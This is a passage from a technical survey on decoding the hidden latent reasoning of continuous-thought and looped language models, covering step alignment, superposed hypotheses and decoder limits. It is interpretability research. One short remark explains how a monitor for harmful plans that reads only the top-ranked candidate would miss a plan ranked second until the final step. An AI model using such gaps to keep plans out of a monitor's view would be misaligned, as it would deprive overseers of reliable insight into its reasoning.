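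The controls undermine the claim that CODI's training method causes the alternation. CODI may still use the alternation, because several models could learn the same procedure. The interventions in *Scratchpad Thinking* are better evidence of whether it does than the pattern itself, but they cover only one model, and the Llama result makes it unsafe to assume that the even-and-odd rule applies to others.

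Aswal and colleagues also measured step alignment, which is how often the first thought holds the first written result, the second thought holds the second, and so on. It fell sharply with depth in every model, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. But the measure is very strict. In the puzzle-time problem, the results 30, 40 and 70 reach the top in the right order, in states 1, 4 and 6, yet at most one of them could count as aligned. The decline is good evidence against one step per thought, but much weaker evidence against orderly steps that each take two or more thoughts.

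### How many steps the model keeps separate

To rule out alternative solutions, Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a chain of calculations with a fixed order. The inputs are x_1, x_2 and so on, and the running result s starts at x_1 and follows the rule

s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means taking the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 6 and 9, the middle result is 4 × 6 + 1 = 25, and the answer is 25 × 9 + 1 = 226, which leaves 26. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem. Their main model had three layers and six latent thoughts.

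On two-hop problems, the middle result was readable in all six thoughts. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and probes identified it almost perfectly. Liang and Pan replaced the state at one position with the state from a donor problem that had the same last input but a different middle result. Replacing the first thought switched the model to the donor's answer 80.1% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the second, 0.5% for the fifth and 0% for the sixth.

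The later thoughts also carried information. In another experiment, Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one latent position, blocking the others and the start and end markers. The model kept 80% of its accuracy when it could read only the fourth thought, and 28% when it could read only the sixth. The results of the two experiments probably differ because the model holds several copies of the middle result. Replacing the first thought changes the copies that come after it, while replacing the sixth leaves five earlier copies intact. Since more than one thought holds the value, the unit that passes the test here is the run of thoughts carrying it.

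The last hop happens outside the latent thoughts, so even a perfect reading of them would miss it. The final input goes almost directly to the answer position, where the model combines it with the middle result. When Liang and Pan corrupted the final input, restoring the latent thoughts had no effect, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer brought accuracy back to 100%.

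On three-hop problems, the model usually represented both middle results in order, with the second appearing near the end of its latent reasoning. In some training runs, only the second was readable. On problems with four or more hops, the lens and probes detected only the last one or two middle results, even when there were 31 hops. On a seven-hop problem, for instance, s_6 appeared in the early thoughts and s_7 in the later ones, with no sign of s_2 to s_5. Giving the model as many as 20 latent thoughts on 31-hop problems did not reliably restore the missing results.

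Liang and Pan suggest that the model may not need the intermediate results. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 turns 50 possible values into only five. More generally, multiplication merges every d values into one, where d is the greatest common divisor of the multiplier and the modulus. With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers merge values, so the early steps of a long chain soon have little effect on the answer. With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier merges values, and the model has to carry the full result through every step. On long chains with that modulus, its accuracy dropped sharply and the last intermediate result disappeared from its thoughts. When Liang and Pan replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup rules, they found the same contrast between rules that merged values and rules that did not.

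This affects what counts as the output of a step. If x_6 is 10, then s_6 depends only on the remainder of s_5 after division by 5. A model could keep only that remainder, and a decoder for the full value of s_5 would then fail even though the model had what it needed to compute s_6. The model's steps may therefore be coarser than those in the written solution, and a search for the written steps alone would miss them.

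The stepwise traces that do appear seem to come from training on written solutions. The traces remained when Liang and Pan removed the term that aligns the student with the teacher, but disappeared when they also stopped training the teacher to write out the steps. Methods for dividing CODI's reasoning may therefore depend on a pattern the model learned from text.

### What repeats inside each loop

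With enough loops, a recurrent-depth model's states often settle into a repeating cycle rather than a single state. Suppose each loop applies layer A and then layer B, and a loop leaves the state x unchanged, so that B(A(x)) = x. The state between the layers, y = A(x), then also repeats, because A(B(y)) = y. But x and y can be very different, so the state can keep changing a lot from layer to layer even when further loops no longer change the result.

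In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model with loops added after its original training. On 256 GSM8K problems, they measured how far each layer's state was from its value at the 128th loop. The states settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and the looped Llama but kept drifting in Ouro.

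A method that marks a new step whenever the state changes therefore has to compare the same layer from one loop to the next. If it compared neighbouring layers, it would keep marking new "steps" even after the model had finished. Ouro is harder to divide into steps because its states keep changing at every layer, and some of that change may have nothing to do with new reasoning.

The layers within a loop also do different work. Researchers describe three stages in ordinary language models. Attention spreads widely over earlier tokens in the mixing stage, the states are most useful to a probe in the embedding stage, and the model sharpens its prediction of the next token in the refinement stage. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models tend to repeat such stages within every loop. In Ouro, one loop resembles the full depth of an ordinary Llama model. In the looped Llama, the layers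 before and after the loop handle the beginning and end of the process, and the loop repeats the middle. Huginn is an exception. Its mixing pattern did not match that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues knew of, and they attribute this to the way it rescales its states at every layer.

These stages can make a decoder's output misleading. In Ouro's later loops, the first layers convert the state out of the form that predicts the next word, so the logit lens becomes less accurate early in the loop and recovers towards the end. A rule that places step boundaries where the lens's output changes would add a boundary there even if the model kept the same intermediate result. Reading the state at the same point in each loop avoids this.

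A single layer is a poor choice for a reasoning step. The mixing stage gathers information from other tokens whatever the problem is about, and nothing in the stage itself corresponds to a statement like "this produces 40". The stages are more useful for choosing where in a loop to decode than for dividing the reasoning into steps.

### Whether one loop makes one step

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) tested the correspondence directly on a task where every intermediate step is known. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links that join 16 numbered nodes into a single closed circuit. The model has to name the node reached after a given number of hops from a starting node. For example, four hops from node 3 might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. The models received no supervision on the intermediate nodes during training.

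Sesodia and colleagues trained a probe after every layer to identify each node on the route. They counted a node as readable when the probe was at least 50 percentage points more accurate than a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The table shows the results for eight-hop problems in three models, each of which applies 32 layers in total.

| Layers per loop | Loops | How the model used its loops |
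|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three training runs, finishing by loop 12 |
| 4 | 8 | Roughly one hop per loop, but two loops for the first hop and two hops in one later loop |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops in a single loop, finishing in loop 4 |

The amount of reasoning in one loop therefore varies. Each loop handled roughly one hop when the model had at least as many loops as hops, and several hops otherwise. This pattern did not always hold, even when the model had more loops than hops. In the remaining run of the 16-loop model, the answer became readable by loop 10, but hops two to seven never did. For comparison, in an ordinary model with 32 separate layers working on a four-hop problem, nothing beyond the starting node was readable through layer 25. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30.

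The eight-loop model used the states that the probes could read. Sesodia and colleagues ran the model on a donor problem with the same circuit but a different starting node, then copied the states at the answer positions into its computation on the original problem. In two of three training runs, the model always gave the donor's answer when they copied the states after the second loop or later. In the third, this required copying them after the sixth loop or later.

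A harder version of the experiment used a donor with a different circuit. If the copied state held only the current node, the model should have continued from the donor's node along the links in its own circuit. It did so in only one of five training runs, and in none for the 16-loop model. A probe can decode a loop's output as "now at node 6", but the state apparently contains more than the node, or holds the node in a form tied to the donor's circuit. Most of these models therefore fail the second part of the test for a good unit.

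These models are small, with at most about 26 million parameters, and were trained on one artificial task. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a step-by-step chain in Huginn. Sesodia and colleagues point out that Lu's group used the logit lens and no probes, and that Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, so either the decoder or the training could explain the difference.

### Steps that overlap, merge or run in parallel

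Where a step ends can also depend on the decoder. In one run of the eight-loop model, the logit lens showed one node at a time and never assigned more than 10% probability to a node the model had already passed, but probes could still read each passed node for about two more loops. The steps therefore overlap when read with probes but not with the lens, and both readings of the same states are correct. The lens is closer to what the model would write if it stopped at that point, but it followed every hop in only one training run for each number of loops.

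In continuous-thought models, a step may need several thoughts at once. When Aswal and colleagues ran GPT-2 models on corrupted arithmetic problems, restoring one thought from the clean run recovered only a little of the original output. Restoring all the thoughts together recovered the most in Coconut, CODI and the perturbed-curriculum model. On Llama, restoring them together had a strong effect only for CODI.

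Models can also merge steps, as Coconut seems to have done when it added all three people's crabs at once. Some steps have no natural order, such as 10 × 3 and 5 × 8, whose results don't depend on each other. A model could calculate them in either order or in the same state, so a method that requires the order in the written solution would count a harmless difference as an error. A dependency graph is a better target than a list because it records that 70 depends on both 30 and 40 without putting those two in order. Dilgren and Wiegreffe use such a graph when they search for a known solution, and require only that the inputs to a calculation appear before its result.

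Even that requirement can fail. In the medals problem, 39 appears in the second latent thought, one thought before the 17 it should be calculated from. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed Izzy's shortfall from five medals to six, the correct values became 16 and 38. But 40 appeared in the second thought, 16 in the third and 40 again in the fifth, and the model answered 400. The model seems to have taken the total from an early, slightly wrong estimate instead of adding 22 and 16. Yet on the original problem, 22 + 17 = 39 had passed all three checks in their procedure for recovering an unknown solution, so the procedure accepted it as the step behind the fifth thought.

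That procedure also has to assume where the steps are. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in each thought as the result of one calculation. It then looks for that calculation's inputs in the question, among earlier results, and in the thought one position back for Coconut or two positions back for CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe set this distance separately for each kind of model, so their method does not find the spacing of the steps itself.

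## Reading several hypotheses held in one state

Dilgren and Wiegreffe take only the highest-ranked number in each thought, which assumes that a thought holds one hypothesis at a time. Hao and colleagues, however, proposed that an early latent thought in Coconut holds several possible next steps and that the model drops the wrong ones as it continues. If they are right, a decoder that reports one value per state misses most of the reasoning. Researchers still disagree about whether trained models reason this way, partly because they use the word "superposition" for different things.

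### Features, word probabilities and hypotheses

A hidden state normally carries many facts at once. In the problem about crosswords and sudokus, one vector could record that the last result was 30, that the quantity is in minutes and that the next token should be a number. Each fact has its own direction, and the state is roughly their sum. When a model represents more such features than the vector has dimensions, interpretability researchers say the features are in superposition. These facts can all be true at the same time.

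A model's probabilities for the next word do compete. Partway through the same problem, a model might give 60% to "30" and 40% to "40", though it can write only one. Such a split doesn't show that the model has worked out what would follow from each number. The alternatives may not even concern the reasoning. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) gives the example of a mixture of "(" and "{", which reflects only uncertainty about punctuation.

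Superposed hypotheses are candidate steps or answers that the model carries forward together. If a state holds two possible locations in a maze, B and C, the next state should hold the places that B and C lead to. A single snapshot can't establish this, because the evidence is in how later computation uses each candidate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition as a distribution over candidate continuations in one hidden state. An ordinary probability distribution over next words would also fit that definition, so they must check how the distribution changes from one thought to the next.

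### A graph search that keeps every branch

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Reasoning by Superposition* how a transformer could carry hypotheses forward in this way. (This is not the Zhu of the Ouro study.) Their task uses a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way links. The model receives the links, a root node and two possible destinations, and has to identify which destination can be reached from the root. Breadth-first search solves this by finding every node one link from the root, then every node two links away, and so on.

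Each node v has an embedding u_v, the vector that represents its token. In the construction, all embeddings have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular to one another. If V_i is the set of nodes within i links of the root, the thought after i steps is

t_i = (1/√|V_i|) Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_i

Suppose the root is A and the links are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E. The first thought is (A + B + C)/√3, and the second is (A + B + C + D + E)/√5. To check whether a node is in a thought, a reader takes the inner product of the thought and the node's embedding, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. For the second thought, the inner product is 1/√5, about 0.45, for each of the five nodes and 0 for every other node.

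A transformer with two layers can compute each thought from the previous one:

1. In the first layer, a marker token after each link copies the link's source and target into separate parts of its own vector.
2. In the second layer, the thought attends to every link whose source it contains and adds that link's target. A thought that holds A, B and C therefore attends to B→D and C→E and picks up D and E.
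3. A feed-forward step deletes any node whose weight is below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal. Normalisation then restores the length to 1.

At the answer position, the model picks whichever destination has more weight in the last thought. The number of thoughts needed is at most the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest route between any two nodes. The best method known for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its reasoning takes on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, so the real gap may be smaller.

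Zhu and colleagues then tested whether training produces something similar. They trained a two-layer model with 768 numbers per hidden state, starting from random weights, on ProsQA problems that take three or four steps. Every node had its own token, and the training target after i thoughts was the i-th node on the correct path. The model was almost always right, where guessing gives 50%. Two-layer models that wrote out their steps or answered immediately scored about 75%, and a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps scored 83%.

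The inner products broadly matched the construction. Nodes within i links of the root scored clearly higher against the i-th thought than nodes further away. But the nodes were not weighted equally. Those exactly i links away, the search frontier, scored higher than those the search had already passed, and those on the correct path scored highest. The second layer's attention shows which links the model followed as it produced each thought. In the table, each group of links except the first includes the groups below it.

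| Links starting from | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Reachable nodes | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier nodes | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Frontier nodes on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At the first thought, the model follows every branch about equally. By the fourth, the average reachable link gets hardly more attention than an unreachable one, and most of the attention goes to the correct path. The equal-weight formula therefore describes only the early thoughts well. The attention pattern is still much better evidence of superposed hypotheses than a list of likely words would be, because the model attends to the links that extend several of the nodes it holds.

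### Why training keeps the alternatives

The training target is always a single node, yet the trained model keeps several. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, a follow-up by the same group, explain this with one quantity, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to links that start at nodes it contains. If λ_v is the weight of node v in the current thought, its weight in the next one is

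β_v = λ_v + μ Σ λ_u, summed over all nodes u in the thought that link to v

When μ is zero, the search does not advance. When μ is very large, nodes with many incoming links crowd out the others. Training changes μ at a rate proportional to d* − F(μ), where d* is the number of links into the correct next node from nodes in the thought. F(μ) is the average of the same count over all nodes, weighted by the probability that the model gives each node, and it rises as μ rises. So μ grows until F(μ) equals d*, which leaves comparable weights on several nodes. If the correct node has the most incoming links, however, μ grows without limit.

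Nearby links aren't enough to identify the correct neighbour, so the model does best by spreading its prediction over the neighbours. Coconut feeds that whole spread back into the model and the next thought extends all of it, so in this setting an ordinary spread over next words becomes a superposition of hypotheses.

In experiments, the difference in attention scores between frontier links and other links rose, then levelled off at around 60 after about 125 passes through the training data. When training instead rewarded the model for predicting any reachable node, the difference kept growing, as the theory predicts. A model trained with at most two thoughts also attended to the frontier during its third and fourth thoughts. The theory covers a simplified model with perpendicular embeddings, linear attention and a first layer that already copies the links correctly.

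### How many candidates a simple readout can separate

Embeddings can all be exactly perpendicular only if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens, so its embeddings can at best be nearly perpendicular. A token absent from a thought therefore no longer scores exactly zero. An idealised calculation shows how many candidates an inner product can still pick out.

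Let the state be a normalised sum of k embeddings that point in random directions in d dimensions:

h = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_k)/√k

Each candidate in the sum scores about 1/√k, because its inner product with itself is 1 and the other terms nearly cancel. An absent word's score is random, with an average of zero and a typical size of 1/√d. The highest score among N absent words is about √(2 ln N / d). The readout fails when the two are equal:

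1/√k = √(2 ln N / d), so k = d / (2 ln N)

For d = 768 and N = 50,257, the best absent word scores about 0.17 and the limit is about 35 candidates. Five candidates score 0.45 each, well above the best absent word. With 35, a typical candidate scores no higher than that word. The same random interference also lowers the scores of some words that are present, so the weakest candidate starts to fall below the best absent word at roughly 15 to 20 candidates.

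Equal weights give the best case. The squared weights add up to 1, so if the leading candidate has a weight of 0.9, at most six others can score above 0.17. The calculation also assumes that the state holds nothing else. If half of its squared length goes to other features, the limit falls to about 18. Finally, the calculation assumes that embeddings point in random directions, but real embeddings of related words are similar, so 50 may score well even when it is absent, just because 30 and 40 are present.

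Other changes raise the limit. A reader who knows that the answer is one of 40 nodes has far fewer wrong words to exclude, and the formula gives a limit of 104, more than the number of nodes. The limit applies to this readout, not to the state itself. Specifying which 35 of 50,257 words are present takes a little over 400 bits, while 768 numbers at 16 bits each can store 12,288 bits. A decoder that looks for the best combination of words, instead of scoring each word separately, could in principle recover more.

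Some experimental evidence supports a limit that depends on width. In *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) gave small models four digits and asked for the smallest non-negative total they could make by putting a plus or minus sign before each one. For the shorter list 2, 1, 4, the answer is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. Four digits allow 16 combinations of signs, and the researchers trained the models so that each thought held the running totals from a chosen number of these combinations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

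| Combinations held at once | 16 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

In the narrowest model, holding all 16 instead of eight cost 12 points. In the wider models, it made almost no difference.

Crowding can't explain every effect of width, though. On graph problems, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got 96.0% from a model with two layers of 768 dimensions and 72.4% from one with 12 layers of 320, each with about 15 million parameters. The vocabulary had only 40 tokens, so even the narrower model had enough dimensions for all the token vectors to be perpendicular. The narrower model scored 70.0% without its thoughts, which suggests that it had mostly learned another way to solve the problems.

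### What a ranked list leaves out

Even a correct list of candidates doesn't show which values belong together. If the last two links in the example graph were B→E and C→D, the second thought would still be (A + B + C + D + E)/√5, the same vector as before, although every two-step route would have changed. A reader who has the graph can work out the routes from the links. With a less formal problem, the reader may have nothing like the graph to consult. For example, the words "copy", "delete", "file" and "backup" could come from a plan to copy the file and delete the backup, or to copy the backup and delete the file.

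Training can preserve some of this structure. In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) train each thought so that its vocabulary projection matches a weighted mixture of the tokens in one written step. With equal weights, 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 give the same mixture. If each token instead gets 0.9 times the weight of the one before it, the three tokens get 37%, 33% and 30%, so the two expressions give different mixtures. They prove that the order is recoverable whenever no two sets of positions have the same total weight. On arithmetic, accuracy was 57.2% with these weights and 54.2% with equal weights. But the method records the order of tokens only within one step. For graph search, its target uses equal weights over the frontier, so the projection shows which nodes are on the frontier but not the routes to them.

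The meaning of a candidate's weight is also unclear. It could reflect the probability the model assigns to the candidate, or which branch the model will extend next. In *Emergence of Superposition*, a node with two incoming links gains twice as much weight as a node with one if the source nodes have equal weights, regardless of how probable the node is or whether the model will extend it next. Gozeten's training target defines weight precisely, as the share of selected combinations that pass through a given total. Most models have no such target. The inner product doesn't justify reading a weight of 0.6 as 60% confidence.

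A series of lists can help show when the model dropped a branch, which a single list can't do. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, ran Huginn for 30 loops on 260 multiple-choice questions and read its answer probabilities after every loop. When asked what starfish are, the model first spread its probability over the four options, then favoured "fish", and later switched to "echinoderm". On 32% of the standard questions, one answer led for at least three loops before another took the lead and kept it. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

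These are the probabilities Huginn would have output if stopped at each loop, so the readout itself is sound. But it shows only a spread over answers, which the model could produce without following four lines of reasoning. Each curve also averages 25 orderings of the options, so an even spread could come from confident but different guesses under different orderings. An answer that loses the lead may keep some probability, or it may fall below what the decoder can detect and still influence later loops.

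### Whether trained models search this way

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models that had no training in latent reasoning, models fine-tuned for it after ordinary pretraining, and models trained with latent thoughts from the start. They found signs of superposition only in the last group.

For the untrained case, they used Soft Thinking, which feeds an ordinary model a mixture of token embeddings weighted by the model's own next-token probabilities. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, replacing a mixture with its most likely token barely changed the hidden states (average cosine similarity 0.996), because the average mixture was already more lopsided than a 95-to-5 split between two tokens. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) also cites an analysis in which the top token dominated Soft Thinking's later predictions.

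Rizvi-Martel's team gave Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model, evenly weighted mixtures of random tokens. Its last layers still produced a confident prediction, while those of a copy with random weights did not, and the difference grew during pretraining. The team concludes that pretraining teaches models to commit to one token. The random copy is a weak comparison, because it can't predict anything confidently. A confident last layer also doesn't prove that the middle layers no longer represented the alternatives.

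The fine-tuned models included Coconut versions of GPT-2 and of SmolLM2 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. On ProsQA, where fine-tuned models hardly need their thoughts, the final answer dominated the logit lens readings from the first position onward. In a model that wrote out its steps, the readings showed the correct next node first and the final answer only at the end. The Coconut models appear to find the answer while processing the question and then repeat it in every thought.

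In the models trained from scratch, by contrast, the thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node but kept a substantial share on its wrong neighbours, and their contents changed from thought to thought. Without the thoughts, the two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because models trained to name the i-th node after i thoughts name a node near the root when they have none.

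A 12-layer model trained from scratch also relied on its thoughts, with its score dropping from 91.2% to 34.1%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference from GPT-2. Pretraining may explain it, but the models trained from scratch also had a tiny vocabulary and a different curriculum that never trained them on a complete written solution, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

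Aswal and colleagues re-examined the pattern that first suggested breadth-first search. Hao and colleagues had found that the probability spreads over several nodes early on and later concentrates on those that lead to the target. Following their method, Aswal and colleagues stopped a fine-tuned model after k latent thoughts, supplied the word "Every", and measured the probability of each node name the model could write next. They looked at nodes one link from the root after one thought, and at nodes two links away after two.

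Coconut showed this pattern again, but so did Pause-as-thought, the control without feedback. In the perturbed-curriculum model, the pattern reversed, with probabilities high near the root and falling with depth. CODI showed only a weak version. The feedback loop therefore isn't needed for the pattern, and the curriculum can create or reverse it. That makes sense, because the test has the model do what Coconut's curriculum trains it to do, which is to write a step after some latent positions.

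This result doesn't prove that Coconut holds only one candidate, because pause-as-thought could also weigh several nodes in parallel as it processes the question. But Aswal and colleagues also object that the total probability on candidate nodes closely followed the probability on nodes leading to the target, whereas superposition requires wrong candidates to be present as well. On arithmetic, few thoughts in any of their models decoded to two or more different intermediate results.

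Sampling gives more favourable results for arithmetic. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) first improved Coconut's training by mixing in earlier stages. They then had the model reason in latent thoughts for a few steps and randomly sampled 100 continuations in text. For comparison, they fixed the same number of written steps and sampled the rest. The table shows the average number of different next steps and the percentage of problems that at least one of the 100 samples solved.

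| Steps before sampling | Next steps, latent | Next steps, written | Solved at least once, latent | Solved at least once, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 82.3 | 62.2 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 69.1 | 44.1 |

Latent thoughts leave more options open than written ones. The number of different final answers fell steadily as the latent reasoning got longer, from 28.4 to 15.8, which Cui and colleagues describe as implicit pruning. But the most common answer was correct about as often after one latent step as after one written step (44.2% against 44.1%), and less often after five (39.4% against 43.6%). The variety could come from several lines of reasoning or from one imprecise value, since a state that vaguely represents a number near 40 would also produce many different continuations.

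### Training models to hold several candidates

Defenders of the idea can accept most of these negative results, since the original construction describes a model trained on graph search and doesn't cover a fine-tuned GPT-2. They can also train superposition directly. In Gozeten's method, the target for each thought is a distribution over running totals, and the model feeds back the matching mixture of token embeddings. The mixing weights therefore describe the fed-back vector exactly, though later positions can also attend to lower-layer states that the weights don't describe. On the sign problem, this method scored 98.9%, against 92.6% for Coconut and 84.9% for written steps.

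MUX scored 99.6% on the same kind of problem. On a version of the Game of 24, where the model decides whether five cards can make 24, it scored 88.7%, ahead of Gozeten's method at 85.0%, written steps at 84.3% and Coconut at 78.6%. This accuracy is weaker evidence of parallel search than Suleymanzade and colleagues claim. They take it as direct confirmation because they allowed only one thought per level of the search, too few to try the branches one at a time. But a model that answered immediately scored 74.4% on the Game of 24, so part of the task can be solved without explicit search. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, also found that Coconut can produce plausible latent traces while relying on shortcuts.

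Closely supervising a model's latent thoughts may reduce the variety of hypotheses it can hold. Cui and colleagues infer this trade-off from results in GPT-2, where the improved Coconut gave an average of 15.8 different final answers and CoLaR, which supervises its thoughts much more closely, gave 3.2. Their Llama results support it less well, since CoLaR gave 7.6 answers and the loosely supervised CODI gave 6.4. MUX's targets can include several candidates, so close supervision need not remove them. More varied examples alone may not be enough, because Coconut and CODI gained nothing from extra valid solutions in the experiments that *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* cites.

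### What to assume when reading a state

A reader's starting assumption should depend on how the model learned latent reasoning. If it began as an ordinary language model and then had Coconut or CODI training, several high-ranked words are most likely alternatives for what it might write next. If it was trained from scratch on search problems, or its training targets contained several candidates, a reader should expect the state to hold more than one hypothesis and report all those that stand out from the noise. Neither assumption is safe for Ouro or Huginn, which looped throughout pretraining. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not test looped models.

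In every case, a reader can check whether the next state contains what should follow from each candidate. If the current state holds both B and C, the next state should contain the successors of both, and removing B should remove only the successors that depend on it. Scores for words from unrelated problems give a safer estimate of the noise than the idealised figure of 0.17. A candidate that scores below the estimated noise level may still be present.

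A monitor for harmful plans that flags any harmful word in the list of candidates will also flag options the model never develops. If it reads only the top candidate, it will miss a plan that ranks second until the last step.

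## What decoders recover from hidden states

A hidden state may hold several hypotheses or a clear intermediate result, but a person sees only what the decoder recovers. Decoders range from the logit lens, which needs no training, to language models that write out a whole solution. The table compares four kinds of decoder.

| Decoder | What it assumes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The state has the same form as the states from which the model picks words | A ranked list of single tokens |
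| Linear map | Researchers have written solutions to the same problems and know which thoughts match which steps | A hidden state for each written step |
| Trained language decoder | Researchers have examples of states with correct descriptions | Sentences |
| Built-in decoder | The model learned to reason in a code that the decoder can expand | A whole worked solution |

Trained and built-in decoders give the most readable output. But they are language models, so they can write plausible text regardless of what the hidden state contains.

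### Searching lists of words for a solution

The ten top-ranked tokens at each of Coconut's seven states give a reader 70 tokens to make sense of. Dilgren and Wiegreffe automate part of this work with a backtracking search, which checks whether the lists contain a known solution in a possible order:

1. List the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent position and at the answer position.
2. Turn the known solution into a dependency graph.
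3. Check that the final answer is in the list at the answer position. If the model answered correctly, it always is.
4. Look for the inputs to the last calculation, starting at the last latent position and moving backwards. Whenever an intermediate result turns up, start looking for its inputs too, at earlier positions.
5. Count the solution as found if every number in the graph has a place.

In the problem about crosswords and sudokus, the search starts from 70 and finds 40 and 30 in earlier states. It then finds 5 and 8 in state 3, and 10 and 3 in state 0. The search locates every number, so the solution counts as found.

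Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search on 1,194 arithmetic problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found the original gold trace in 54% of correctly answered problems, and either that trace or another known valid solution in 65%. The figure rose to 93% when numbers from the question could serve as inputs without appearing in the thoughts. For Coconut on Llama and both CODI models, the search found a solution in 65% to 71% of correct answers under this looser rule, but in only 8% to 17% when all inputs had to appear in the thoughts. The thoughts of these three models generally show intermediate results but not the numbers used to compute them.

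Allowing numbers from the question is reasonable, because the model can attend to the question at any point. But it also makes the test much easier, since a two-step problem then requires only one intermediate result to appear in the thoughts.

Ten tokens per position might be enough to match almost any solution by chance. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each problem's lists for five solutions borrowed from other problems with the same number of steps. At least one of the five turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, even with question numbers allowed, so the lists are not so broad that any solution of the right length would fit. This control is fairly easy to pass, though, because most numbers in a borrowed solution are unrelated to the problem. A harder control would combine the problem's own numbers wrongly, for example 10 × 8 and 5 × 3.

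The baseline also can't show that the model followed the solution the search found. When the models answered incorrectly, the search still found a gold trace 24% to 36% of the time. A trace that ends in the right answer can't fully explain a wrong one, so treating these traces as the model's reasoning would be a mistake. In the cases Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe, the thoughts encode an incorrect solution more strongly than the correct one.

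The search finds longer solutions less often. On problems the model answers correctly, with numbers from the question allowed, its success rate falls from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI, both on GPT-2. This is only partly because longer solutions have more intermediate results to find. If each result independently had the same chance of appearing as the one in a two-step problem, the five-step rates would be about 96% and 52%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for longer solutions, but models that merge steps would produce the same pattern.

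Some searches fail because of notation. In one problem, a farm has 120 watermelons and 30% are ready to harvest. The known solution writes the percentage as 30/100, so the search needs to find 100. Coconut's first thought shows 30 but not 100, so the search fails even though the model answers correctly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe regard their results as a lower bound for this reason.

Other features of the search can produce false matches. The logit lens returns single tokens, so the search lets the first non-zero whole-number token stand for a longer number, and a 5 can count as 0.5. The search also ignores operators, because signs such as + and × rarely appear in the lists. Finding 2, 2 and 4 therefore doesn't show whether the model added or multiplied. Finally, ten tokens cover some models better than others. They hold at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem for three of the models,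 but CODI on Llama needs about 5,000 tokens to reach that share.

### Mapping thoughts onto written steps

A linear map can work even when the contents of a thought don't correspond to single words. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used one in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* to compare latent thoughts with written reasoning. They worked with Coconut and CODI versions of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

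They took 1,000 GSM8K training problems and collected both latent thoughts and a written solution for each. For written step t, they recorded c_t, the final hidden state at the end of the step. They then averaged a block of neighbouring latent thoughts that a rule of thumb assigned to the same step, giving z_t. The map f multiplies z_t by a learned matrix, and training makes the result point in the same direction as c_t. The measure of fidelity is cosine similarity:

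cos(f(z_t), c_t) = f(z_t) · c_t / (|f(z_t)| × |c_t|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The map raised this similarity by 0.61 compared with using the latent thoughts unchanged. In a separate test with the logit lens, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. Chang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are compressed but faithful encodings of the written steps.

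The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the gain of 0.61 suggests. The map returns a vector, so a person still needs another decoder to get words or numbers from it. The unchanged thoughts are also a poor baseline. Before the mapping, latent thoughts and written steps form separate clusters, so a map could gain a lot by moving every thought to the middle of the written-step cluster, without distinguishing a step that produced 30 from one that produced 40. A better baseline would be the average written step, or a step from another problem.

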